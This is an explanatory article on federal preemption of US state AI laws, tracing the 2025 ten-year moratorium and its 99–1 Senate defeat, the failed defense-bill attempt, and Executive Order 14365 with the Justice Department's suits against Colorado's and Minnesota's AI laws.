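# Federal preemption of state AI laws and the proposed ten-year moratorium

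## What is federal preemption, and why do some want it for state AI laws?

Federal preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. It rests on the Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the US Constitution, which makes valid federal law prevail over state law where the two conflict. In the debate over artificial intelligence, preemption refers to a proposal that Congress stop states from regulating some or all of AI on their own. States have enacted hundreds of AI laws since 2024, Congress has passed no general AI statute, and many companies would rather be regulated by one legislature than by fifty. In May 2025 the House voted for a moratorium that would have banned enforcement of state AI laws for ten years, but the Senate later removed it by a vote of 99–1. As of early December 2026, no federal statute generally preempts state AI laws.

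Preemption is express when Congress writes it into a statute. It is implied when courts infer it, either because state law conflicts with federal law or because federal rules are meant to occupy the whole field. Where the wording is unclear, courts may apply a presumption against preemption. Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, describe this presumption as a reluctance to read a federal law as overriding the states' historic powers over health, safety and welfare unless Congress plainly meant it to. They add that lawyers disagree about how far the presumption applies to express preemption.

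A preemptive statute can set a floor, which lets states be stricter than federal law, or a ceiling, which does not. It may also contain a savings clause, which lists the state laws it leaves standing. Nutrition labeling is a simple example of express preemption with a ceiling. In the late 1980s, many states were considering their own labeling bills, and food manufacturers asked Congress for a single rule. Congress wrote tough federal requirements that states could enforce but not change, according to *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment. Under a floor, any state could have required more on the label.

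### What the states have enacted

Five laws show the range of what is at stake.

Colorado's SB 24-205, signed in 2024, targeted algorithmic discrimination. It covered developers, who build AI systems, and deployers, who use them, when a system helped make "consequential" decisions about matters such as housing, jobs or health care. Developers had to document their systems and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The law never took full effect. A federal court blocked it in April 2026 (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*), and the state has since replaced it with a narrower one.

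California's SB 53 (2025), a frontier safety law, requires developers of the most capable models to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and respect whistleblower protections. California's AB 2013 (2024) requires developers of generative AI to post summaries of their training data.

New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53 but sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting critical safety incidents. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and applies to large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026).

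Texas's TRAIGA (2025) began as a bill much like Colorado's, but the legislature narrowed it before passing it. According to Fu and Phillips-Robins, the final law clarifies that existing antidiscrimination law covers AI, bans intentionally using AI to violate constitutional rights, and requires state agencies to disclose their own use of AI.

The number of such laws depends on what one counts. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) is a trade group that, according to CFO Dive, lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google. Its *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) tallied AI bills state by state, using National Conference of State Legislatures data updated to July 10, 2025. It counted 1,134 bills introduced that year and 131 enacted, roughly one in nine. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, put the 2025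 totals at over 1,200 introduced and more than 180 enacted. The July cutoff probably accounts for part of the gap, since it fell before the governors of California and New York signed SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Neither tally covers the 2026 sessions.

Advocates of preemption tend to cite the first number, which measures how much lawmaking a company has to watch and how fast its obligations might grow. But most bills die, and companies only have to obey those that become law. Even the count of laws overstates the burden on developers, because Fu and Phillips-Robins found that most of the 107 AI laws states passed in 2024 were narrow. Twenty-two states acted against AI-generated child sexual abuse material or other nonconsensual sexual imagery, seventeen dealt with AI in political advertising, and many of the remaining laws set up study bodies or funded research. Only Colorado imposed broad duties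 on development.

CCIA's table also shows that by July 2025 Texas had enacted 12 AI laws, North Dakota and Utah 10 each, New York 5 and California 3, which suggests that California and New York are not doing all the regulating. These counts don't measure each law's importance, and California's SB 53 alone may matter more to a model developer than all ten of Utah's laws.

### The arguments for a national rule

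The idea of a moratorium predates the 2025 bill by a year. In May 2024 Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute proposed a "learning period", which he then put before Congress's Joint Economic Committee. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential to Fuel Economic Growth and Improve Governance* (Thierer, 2024) proposes that Congress block any new general-purpose AI regulator, new licensing schemes and open-ended liability for algorithms, and preempt state and local rules that interfere with a national market. The pause would limit federal as well as state regulation while lawmakers found out which problems deserved rules. Thierer accepted that education, insurance and law enforcement would need exemptions, and that these would be hard to draw because AI touches almost every field. If no national framework proved workable, states could agree on light rules among themselves.

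Several separate arguments support this position, and they are not equally strong.

The most familiar argument for preemption is the cost of compliance. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, made this argument to a House antitrust subcommittee. *The Vibrant AI Competitive Landscape* (Chilson, 2025) starts from the economist George Stigler's thesis that regulation often protects established firms. Chilson argued that lawyers and paperwork burden startups more than large companies. When one company must obey many differing state laws at once, which supporters of preemption call a "patchwork", the expense multiplies until only the largest companies can afford it. He therefore asked Congress to preempt "restrictive" state AI rules.

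This fits a law like Colorado's SB 24-205, which reached ordinary businesses using AI to make decisions. It fits the RAISE Act much less well, because that act doesn't cover startups with less than $500 million in revenue. The available cost figures also don't separate the cost of differing state laws from the cost of strict regulation. Crenshaw, writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, cites a projection that SB 24-205 would leave Colorado with 40,000 fewer jobs and $7 billion less output by 2030, and describes how the Chamber extrapolated the law's effects to the whole country. Because the extrapolation applies one law to every state, it estimates the cost of strict regulation, which a strict federal statute would also impose.

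A second argument for preemption is that large states can end up setting AI policy for the whole country. A developer that sells one model nationwide may find it simplest to follow the strictest state's rules everywhere, which then bind people who had no vote on them. Thierer (2025) told a House subcommittee at the hearing *AI at a Crossroads* that "Sacramento and Albany should not be dictating AI policy for the entire nation." This argument is in tension with the complaint about a patchwork of state laws. If everyone follows California, there is in effect one standard, and the objection is to its content and to who wrote it. Both problems can exist at once, but for different laws, and a remedy for one may not work for the other.

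Another argument for preemption is that the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate interstate commerce. Even where Congress has not legislated, courts may strike down a state law whose burdens on interstate commerce substantially outweigh its local benefits, under a doctrine known as the dormant Commerce Clause. On this basis, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, published by the venture capital firm a16z, propose that Congress govern the national AI market and states police harmful uses within their borders. Thierer similarly distinguishes between developing AI and using it. He wants Congress to preempt state rules on frontier models outright and give oversight of those models to the National Institute of Standards and Technology and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

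Fu and Phillips-Robins, who thought universal preemption unnecessary, agree with the advocates on this point. They see model development as the part of AI with the strongest case for uniform rules, because the up-front costs are huge, the product is much the same everywhere, and the federal government has national security expertise that states lack.

Competition with China is also part of the case for preemption. If "fear-based policies" slow American AI, Thierer argued, "then China wins." Ryan Hauser, a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, told Reason that the United States lacks "enough breathing room to comfortably tolerate own goals of that magnitude". That may be right, but supporters of preemption still have to show that a given state law slows development enough to matter, and a duty to publish a safety plan burdens developers differently than a licensing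 regime does.

The last argument for preemption is that existing law is enough. Fraud, discrimination and defective products are already illegal, whether or not an algorithm is involved. Frazier and Thierer quote the Massachusetts attorney general's 2024 advice that the state's consumer protection, antidiscrimination and data security laws apply to AI as they would in any other context. Most preemption proposals would leave in place such generally applicable laws, which cover AI only because they cover everyone.

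Existing general laws do leave gaps. Courts typically rule on discrimination after it has happened, and against the employer or landlord. Fu and Phillips-Robins point out that suing the software supplier is harder. General laws are also a poor substitute for SB 53, since a ban on fraud does not require a company to publish a safety plan. Thierer himself said in his 2025 testimony that Congress might need new transparency requirements or tailored liability rules for AI safety.

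### The $600 billion estimate

In November 2025, as Congress considered adding preemption to the annual defense bill, CCIA said preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion from 2026 through 2035. S&P Global (2025) reported the figure as the savings from a ten-year pause on state rules.

The smaller figure is $39 billion in cheaper procurement. Washington spends about $126 billion a year on professional services such as consulting and accounting, or about $1.3 trillion over a decade. CCIA cited a survey finding that workers who use AI are 15% more productive, assumed that uniform rules would raise adoption by 20%, multiplied the two to get 3%, and applied that to the $1.3 trillion. It offered no evidence for the 20%. The multiplication is also correct only if 20% means 20 more workers in every hundred. If it means that adoption rises by a fifth from 40% of workers, close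 to the share CCIA has reported elsewhere for daily use, only eight more workers in every hundred would use AI. The productivity gain would then be 1.2%, and the savings about $16 billion. Under either reading, the government would save the full amount only if contractors passed on the whole gain.

The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue, and that estimate has a more basic problem. CCIA started with a Penn Wharton projection that AI will raise US output by 1.5% by 2035, or about $660 billion that year. It assumed gains would build to that level, counted 17.3% of each year's gain as federal revenue, and added up the ten years. For the scenario without preemption, it used the Congressional Budget Office's baseline with none of the gain added.

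So the calculation counts the entire projected benefit of AI as a benefit of preemption. That would be right only if state laws eliminated all of it for a decade. CCIA itself claims only that "most" of the domestic benefits would be delayed beyond the ten-year window without preemption. If state laws reduced the benefit by a tenth, the same calculation would put the value of preemption at $56 billion. CCIA never estimated how much any state law slows adoption, so its analysis doesn't show whether a tenth is too high or too low.

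An earlier estimate by the same economist, Trevor Wagener, shows how uncertain the figure is. CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (May 2025) put the benefit at up to $269 billion. That estimate had more from procurement ($65 billion) and far less from taxes ($204 billion) than the later one, because it used different forecasts of AI's effect on productivity. State laws had little to do with the change, and the estimated benefit rises roughly with how optimistic the forecasts about AI are.

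### The precedents

Advocates' favorite precedent is the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998. It barred state and local governments from taxing internet access and from imposing "multiple and discriminatory" taxes on electronic commerce, such as a tax on online sales that did not apply to sales in shops. The ban was initially set for three years. Congress renewed it in 2001, 2004 and 2007, passed short extensions from 2014, and made it permanent in 2016.

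The proposed AI moratorium resembles the Internet Tax Freedom Act, with which Congress shielded a young general-purpose technology from fifty sets of rules. That law also began as a temporary pause, and Congress did not replace the state taxes with a federal internet tax. CCIA's *Learning from Internet Tax Freedom* (2025) argues that the policy worked. It uses a study estimating that taxes raising broadband prices by 2.5% would have reduced the number of connections by about 5 million, and from this calculates a gain of roughly $48 billion in 2014 output.

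But the estimate depends on a known relation between price and demand, and no one has established anything comparable for an AI transparency rule. The act was also far narrower than a ban on AI regulation, since it left states free to police fraud, privacy and safety online, including through internet-specific laws. And while blocking a tax reduces a state's revenue, blocking a safety or discrimination law harms the people it protected.

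Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, is the other internet-era model. Under it, websites are not treated as the publisher of what their users post, and it expressly overrides inconsistent state law. Like a moratorium, it shielded a new industry from state liability without creating a regulator. But it did so through a permanent federal rule on one issue, liability for other people's speech, and it let states enforce any law consistent with that rule. It exempted federal criminal and intellectual property law. The closest AI counterpart is Chilson's separate proposal that Congress limit the liability of general-purpose model developers when third parties misuse their products.

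Frazier and Thierer also cite the Telecommunications Act of 1996 as a case where Congress removed state barriers without replacing them with a new regulatory regime. The example fits poorly because the Federal Communications Commission continued to regulate the industry, and Thierer himself had complained in 2024 that it regulated too much.

Fu and Phillips-Robins reviewed a century of new technologies, from aviation to nuclear power, and found that Congress does not typically preempt state law without replacing it with a federal rule, and that it rarely preempts an entire policy area. Congress has usually acted after conflicting state laws began to multiply but before they became entrenched. The Internet Tax Freedom Act is an unusual precedent for preempting state law without a federal replacement.

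Their closest match for the large-state argument is Vermont's 2014 law requiring labels on genetically modified food. Less than a month after it took effect, President Obama signed a statute that barred such state laws and set a much weaker federal standard. One state's rule was enough to get Congress to act, but expert opinion was against the rule, and about half the states had similar measures pending. In September 2025 the authors judged that AI regulation had not reached that point, because no other state had followed Colorado. Colorado has since retreated, while California and New York have adopted frontier safety laws that look broadly similar. This weakens the argument that state rules conflict, but it may strengthen the case for a federal version, since the authors thought federal law might usefully begin with transparency for model developers.

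They also warn that a single regulator would not necessarily be lenient. The Food and Drug Administration and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission both oversee national markets, and critics fault both for slowing innovation.

### Objections and replies

Opponents of preemption say that states are useful testing grounds, especially when nobody yet knows which rules work. Thierer replies that the idea fails when one or two big states impose their experiment on everyone. An essay in Lawfare adds that an experiment needs an end date, which most state laws lack. Thierer's objection is strong for rules on model development, which are hard to confine to one state, but much weaker for rules on political deepfakes or a state agency's software. States have also learned from one another. Having seen Colorado's example, Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill and Texas scaled back its own.

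Another objection is that Congress has not acted. Sanders and Schneier (2025), in *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*, object to restricting the states when they are evidently the only part of government able to pass consumer protections. An essay published by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) argues instead that state activity gives Congress an excuse to avoid hard decisions, which a moratorium would remove. The history of car emissions limits suggests otherwise. Car makers opposed California's limits, then called for national standards once New York and Pennsylvania began considering their own. An industry already free of state rules has less reason to bargain for federal ones.

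The hardest objection to answer is that a moratorium would leave a gap in regulation. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *A Dangerous Plan to Win the AI Race Is Circulating* acknowledges that companies find uniform laws easier to follow, and it opposes leaving regulation to the states alone. It objects that Congress was moving to stop state legislation "without offering federal legislation in its place". Frazier and Thierer answer that existing state and federal law would still apply and that Congress could pass new rules at any time.

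Fu and Phillips-Robins interpret Supreme Court rulings to mean that, under the Constitution, Congress can forbid states to legislate in a field only if it also creates a federal scheme that regulates private actors there. Riggs argues in *Moratoria After Murphy* that a moratorium on new AI rules could still be lawful.

Some advocates of preemption have meanwhile moved closer to their critics' position on the regulatory vacuum it could leave. In a January 2026 coalition letter from Americans for Prosperity (2026), Chilson and other signatories asked for a *temporary* preemption framework while Congress worked toward "a comprehensive, durable national approach".

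## What would the ten-year moratorium have done, and why did the Senate reject it 99–1?

On May 22, 2025, the U.S. House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 to pass *HR 1*, the long Republican tax and spending bill that contained the moratorium in a short passage. Section 43201 would have given the Commerce Department $500 million to modernize federal computer systems with commercial AI. It would also have barred state and local governments, for ten years, from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce.

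Under the moratorium, states could still have passed AI laws but could not have enforced them until 2035. The section set no federal rules for AI developers or deployers. Apart from the moratorium, it contained only definitions and funding for the federal government's own computers.

### What the House text covered

The moratorium's definitions were broad enough to cover a conventional credit score. An "AI system" was any data system, hardware, tool or utility that runs even partly on AI. An "automated decision system" was any computational process, including ordinary statistical modeling, whose score, classification or recommendation materially influences or replaces a human decision.

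The exceptions protected laws that remove barriers to AI, for example by speeding up permits. They also protected requirements that general laws impose equally on AI and on other technology with comparable functions. Shortly before the vote, the House added an exemption for state laws that carry criminal penalties, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

Colorado's SB 24-205 would have failed this test. Its duties of care and documentation applied only to AI systems, and the House text listed documentation and civil liability among the requirements that states could not impose on AI alone. California's AB 2013 would also have failed, because its training-data disclosure requirements bind only AI developers. Haykel (2025), in *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, rated both laws "likely" to be voided. Haykel wrote for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy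 group that opposed the moratorium, but the moratorium's supporters did want to stop laws of this kind.

An ordinary fraud statute would almost certainly have survived. A swindler who clones a voice with AI breaks the same law as one who imitates it unaided, and fraud is usually a crime. A purely civil fraud law is a harder case than supporters suggested, because the House text joined its conditions for exemption with "and". Read literally, the text exempted a law only if its main purpose was to help AI deployment and it also treated AI like other technology. No fraud law has that purpose. Frazier and Thierer listed the conditions as separate exceptions, which is probably what the drafters meant. They also noted that courts might apply the ban only to laws directly about AI, in which case it would not affect fraud laws.

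Analysts disagreed about whether the moratorium would have blocked state laws on children's safety and deepfakes. Haykel rated 16 state laws and found six likely to be blocked, two unlikely, and eight in between. Those eight included New York's limits on addictive feeds for minors, Utah's restrictions on autoplay and infinite scroll, Wisconsin's disclosure rule for synthetic media in political ads, and Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects people's voices and likenesses from imitation.

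It was unclear whether the moratorium would apply to state social media laws. The algorithm that recommends posts in a feed could count as an automated decision system, even if no one in Congress had feeds in mind. An opinion article for Fox News warned that this reading endangered laws in at least 12 states that require parental consent or age checks. It was also unclear whether a law against deepfakes regulates the AI system or only what someone does with its output. Under the House text, Virginia could still have prosecuted people for violating its synthetic content law, but victims might have lost their right to sue.

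Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, maintained that the later Senate version left such laws alone if they were technology-neutral. Whether these laws were neutral is disputed. The ELVIS Act bans imitating an artist's voice by any technological means, but Tennessee passed it because AI had made imitation easy. Bullock (2025), in *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws*, found very little agreement among experts about whether such a law is "generally applicable", and no court decisions that settle the question.

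Critics also disagreed about how far the ban reached into state government. In *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, written for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, Alvarez (2025) argued that the ban would have violated the Tenth Amendment by stopping state legislatures from setting rules for their own judges' use of AI. Haykel thought that laws on state agencies' own use of AI would probably survive, because they don't regulate AI in interstate commerce.

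### From a ban to a condition on broadband money

Republicans used a budget bill because they held 53 Senate seats, and most bills need 60 votes to end a filibuster. Budget reconciliation lets the Senate pass measures on taxes, spending and the debt limit by simple majority, but the Byrd rule restricts what such a bill may contain. Any senator can object to a provision that has no effect on the budget, or whose budget effect is merely incidental to some other policy. The Senate parliamentarian advises on the objection, and it takes 60 votes to keep a provision that breaks the rule.

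The national association of state legislatures argued that the House version's main effect was to limit state authority. Defenders pointed to the $500 million in the same section and argued, as CCIA had, that a uniform market would raise tax revenue. Even Senator John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, told Fortune (2025) that he didn't know whether the provision would pass.

Cruz responded by making the ban a condition of federal funding. States were already due to receive $42.45 billion from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program, or BEAD, which pays for internet connections in places that lack them. On June 5 the Commerce Committee released a text that added $500 million to BEAD for AI infrastructure and made eligibility depend on states pausing their AI rules, as Roll Call (2025) reported. Cruz's version also dropped the House's exemption for criminal laws. After the parliamentarian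 raised concerns, Cruz tied the condition more closely to the funding. By late June the parliamentarian had cleared the text, which now called the moratorium a "temporary pause" but kept its length at ten years.

Some of the moratorium's supporters liked the new design less. The International Center for Law & Economics (2025) welcomed a pause on state AI laws but warned that linking it to broadband could harm innovation in both fields.

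The two sides then disagreed about how much money a state would put at risk. Cruz's committee said the condition applied "if-and only if" a state chose to take some of the new $500 million, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn't Target BEAD Funding*. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, said it applied to all $42.45 billion. In *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, she argued that every state would have to certify compliance, even one that wanted none of the new money. Commerce had committed the original grants to the states, but the states had not yet committed them to the companies that would build the networks, and Cantwell read the text as freezing that step.

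Bullock and Arnold (2025) gave the most careful reading, which falls between the two, in *The AI Moratorium*, written for the Institute for Law & AI. They agreed with Cruz that the pause was a condition only of the newly available funds. But another clause let Commerce take back "grant funds" from any state that broke the pause, without limiting this to the new money. A state that accepted a share of the $500 million and later enforced an AI law, even by mistake, could lose its whole BEAD grant. A state that declined was safer, but if Commerce withdrew its old grant for another reason, such as poor performance, the state could get that money back only by accepting the AI condition.

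The bargain was lopsided for states such as Utah, which had a BEAD allocation of $317 million and already required some businesses to disclose their use of generative AI. If states had received the same shares of the new $500 million as of the old grants, Utah would have gained less than $4 million while putting its full $317 million at risk.

Arnold and Bullock thought companies could probably also have sued to block AI laws in any state that accepted the money and was therefore bound by the pause, because courts had allowed such suits under similar wording in the Airline Deregulation Act. In *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025), they argued that this created another procedural problem. A promise not to enforce AI laws can be a condition of a grant, but it is hard to describe outside companies' right to sue as one. The parliamentarian did not appear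 to have ruled on that point.

### Supporters and opponents

Large technology companies and their trade associations had asked the White House for preemption earlier in 2025 and then, Alvarez reports, lobbied for the moratorium. The Senate Commerce Committee's *ICYMI*, a release of supporting statements, quoted the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the National Association of Manufacturers, the National Retail Federation and the Consumer Technology Association, along with conservative groups such as the Club for Growth. It also quoted the American Innovators Network, which represents startups. But Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, opposed the moratorium and proposed a federal transparency standard instead.

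The companies' lobbying spending is on record only as a total across all issues. In the second quarter of 2025, Meta spent $5.8 million on federal lobbying, Amazon $4.5 million and Google $3.2 million, according to Axios (2025). Issue One, a group that campaigns against money in politics, counted $36 million from eight technology companies in the first half of the year. Meta's list of lobbying issues included broadcast spectrum, digital trade and children's online safety as well as AI. The totals therefore show how much access the industry could afford, but not how much it spent on the moratorium.

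The industry's push for preemption continued after the Senate vote. In August 2025, investors and executives, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI president Greg Brockman, launched a super PAC called Leading the Future with more than $100 million in commitments. It supports candidates who favor a single national AI policy. (A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates.) Issue One (2026) reported that 11 technology companies and their leading trade associations spent $41.8 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, about 10% more than a year earlier.

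Much of the opposition came from state officials of both parties. A bipartisan group of attorneys general, forty by Cantwell's count, wrote to Congress in May. State legislators from both parties sent their own letter on June 3, with at least 260 signatures according to the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress' proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025). Seventeen Republican governors also objected, according to a Nebraska report carried by Ground News. Many of these officials had signed, sponsored or enforced the laws Congress proposed to suspend.

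Populist and religious conservatives also opposed the moratorium. According to the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigned on the same side, they included the Heritage Foundation, the Institute for Family Studies and guests on Steve Bannon's "War Room" podcast. They objected to the power of large technology companies and raised concerns about children and copyright. These arguments had little in common with the think tanks' free-market case, and they gave Republican senators a conservative reason to vote against the moratorium.

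### The last days

The parliamentarian's final ruling came on Friday, June 27. Cruz still needed votes, and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had become a leading critic over concerns about the ELVIS Act and children's safety. On Sunday, June 29, she and Cruz announced a compromise. It cut the pause to five years and listed several kinds of state law as exempt, including laws on child online safety, child sexual abuse material, and a person's name, image, voice or likeness.

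The exemption covered a listed law only if it addressed AI "without undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. That evening, Arnold and Bullock (2025) explained in *The AI Moratorium* why this condition could defeat the purpose of the list. The ELVIS Act falls almost entirely on AI companies, so its burden on AI is disproportionate almost by definition. A comma before the condition suggested that it applied to every item on the list. Other readings were possible, but companies would have had good reason to contest them in court.

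The R Street Institute called the compromise a path forward, but most of those it was meant to reassure disagreed. The Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment* includes a statement from a coalition of more than 130 organizations, which objected that many of the listed laws "burden AI systems by design". Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, complained that the senators had written the text without its input. The Writers Guild of America East told its supporters to call their senators.

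Blackburn withdrew from the deal on Monday night, about a day after announcing it. She said the wording could let large technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives" (Axios, 2025), and she proposed an amendment to remove the whole provision, with Cantwell as co-sponsor. Cruz withdrew the compromise, which he said President Trump had supported, and blamed its failure on "outside interests". Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1* reports that those he blamed included China and Governor Gavin Newsom of California, but not the Republican officials who had also opposed it.

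Early on July 1, the Senate adopted Blackburn's amendment by 99 votes to 1. Cruz voted for it. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who opposed the larger budget bill, cast the only vote against it.

### What the vote measured

The 99–1 margin overstates how many senators opposed preemption. With every Democrat against the moratorium, four Republican votes were enough to remove it. Once Blackburn had withdrawn her support and Cruz had given up on the measure, senators who favored it had nothing to gain by voting to keep it. *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down* quotes Cruz as saying that many colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter". No one knows whether the five-year version would have passed, because the Senate never voted on it.

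Republicans also objected mostly to this particular moratorium. Axios (2025) reported that some senators thought their own states had good AI laws and some disliked the threat to broadband grants. Blackburn said Congress could not block state laws until it passed "federally preemptive legislation" on children's safety and privacy, so she accepted preemption in principle but wanted a federal replacement first. Alvarez, who opposed the moratorium, likewise attributed its defeat to the way it was drafted to fit the budget rules.

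The House vote is also weak evidence of what members thought of the moratorium. The 215 members in favor were voting for a tax and spending package of more than a thousand pages, and the moratorium was one subsection. Neither chamber held a recorded vote on preemption paired with federal rules.

### The defense bill

In November 2025 House Republican leaders tried again to preempt state AI laws, this time through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill. Congress passes it every year, which makes it attractive to legislators whose proposals might fail alone. The Byrd rule does not apply to it, so Republicans would not have had to disguise preemption as a spending condition. But the bill needs 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, so they would have needed Democratic votes, which they had not needed in June.

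On November 18, Trump publicly called for "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes". Duball noted in *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam* that the president had made no direct public statement during the summer fight, when senators had only Cruz's word for his support, and that his backing might now lead former opponents to support preemption.

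The attempt to revive the moratorium through the defense bill did not win enough support. Republican Governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas opposed it. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, a Republican who had helped defeat the first moratorium, suggested that industry lobbying was behind its return. Jack Reed of Rhode Island, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, said states had to take the lead because Washington had not produced legislation. More than 200 state lawmakers wrote to Congress to oppose using the defense bill, according to PYMNTS.

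Republican leaders left preemption out of the final bill in early December. Within days, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. A draft of the order had been circulating since November.

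## Can the president override state AI laws without Congress?

A president cannot cancel a state law by signing an order. An executive order displaces state law only if it carries out a power that the Constitution or a statute already grants. But a president can direct federal officials to sue states, attach conditions to grants and use their existing regulatory powers. The Trump administration has tried all three since July 2025.

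The White House first turned to grants and regulation in its AI Action Plan, released on July 23, 2025, three weeks after the Senate rejected the moratorium. Under the plan, agencies with discretionary money for AI would consider a state's AI rules when making awards, and could limit funding if those rules made the funding less effective, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Considerations From America's AI Action Plan*. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) would also evaluate whether state AI rules interfere with its work under the Communications Act, according to the FCC's *Carr Applauds President Trump's AI Action Plan* (2025).

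Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on December 11, 2025, added lawsuits to the federal effort against state AI laws and set deadlines. It gives instructions only to federal officials, who must act "consistent with applicable law" (Federal Register, 2025). It also called for recommendations to Congress, which the White House released in March 2026. The order barred the drafters from proposing to preempt lawful state rules on child safety, data centers or a state's own use of AI. These exemptions cover only the recommendations, so the Justice Department could still oppose a child-safety law in court.

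### Suing the states

The order gave the Justice Department 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws, and the department did so on January 9, 2026. The order suggested arguing that state laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, conflict with existing federal regulations or are otherwise unlawful. A second group, which the department formed in November, coordinates the department's own enforcement in cases involving AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*).

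The commerce argument has been difficult to win since *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in tight confinement, and most of the affected farms were in other states. The Supreme Court refused to strike the law down just because it changed how people did business elsewhere. A challenger must usually show that a state discriminates against outsiders, or that the burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds the local benefit. California's SB 53 applies equally to developers inside and outside the state, and many of the largest are based there. The argument that state laws conflict with existing federal regulations is also weak, because there are few federal AI rules.

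In its first case, the department argued that Colorado's SB 24-205 violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, rather than relying on either of these arguments. Elon Musk's company xAI had sued Colorado on April 9, 2026, to block the law, and the department joined the suit, *xAI v. Weiser*, two weeks later. The law held companies responsible for AI decisions that disadvantaged protected groups, but it exempted some uses of AI meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. That exemption left Colorado open to the charge that it was favoring some groups.

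Colorado's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement the same day, and the court blocked enforcement three days later. In the June 2026 commentary for the Washington Legal Foundation, Jung counted this as the task force's first win. But no judge had decided whether the law was constitutional when Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14.

Colorado's original AI law required companies using high-risk AI to adopt a risk management policy and complete a detailed impact assessment, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law But the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). The replacement relies mainly on notifying consumers. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the replacement removes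 "many important safety and testing requirements".

The second case, *xAI v. Ellison*, concerns a narrower law. Minnesota's HF 1606 bars website operators, software developers and others from letting users create realistic images that show an identifiable person's intimate parts when the original photo did not. The penalty is up to $500,000 per violation. Minnesota has said it adopted the ban partly to combat child sexual abuse material. xAI sued on July 27, 2026, five days before the law took effect. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* lists only a First Amendment claim. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reported that the Justice Department supported xAI in August with a statement of interest, which lets the government give its view without becoming a party.

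On September 4, Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law. He found that xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed it and had not shown irreparable harm, and that the public interest tipped "steeply" toward the state. He did not consider whether the First Amendment claim was likely to succeed. On October 2, the Eighth Circuit put the law on hold while xAI appeals, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The one-sentence order gave no reasons, as Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) noted, so it reveals little about how the judges view the free-speech question.

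The department's claim in Colorado and xAI's claim in Minnesota were about equal protection and free speech, not preemption. Preemption can displace a state law that is constitutional, and Congress may then adopt the same rule for the whole country. But the federal government must also respect free speech and equal protection, so if Minnesota's ban violates the First Amendment, Congress could not enact it either. Minnesota could still try again with a narrower law. Winning such cases removes individual laws but does not create a national standard.

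Jung adds that lawsuits can challenge only one law at a time, and that the department will find it harder to sue without a private plaintiff. A civil rights statute lets the attorney general join certain equal-protection suits that someone else has started, but the department needs a separate legal basis to start its own suit against a state.

### Withholding broadband money

The order gave the Commerce Department until March 11, 2026, to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws. The list had to include any law that makes AI models alter truthful outputs, or that forces companies to disclose information in violation of the Constitution. By the same date, Commerce was to make states with listed laws ineligible for BEAD's "non-deployment" funds, the money left after states pay to build networks. Other agencies were to consider whether they could make discretionary grants conditional on states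 not enacting conflicting AI laws, or not enforcing them during the grant period.

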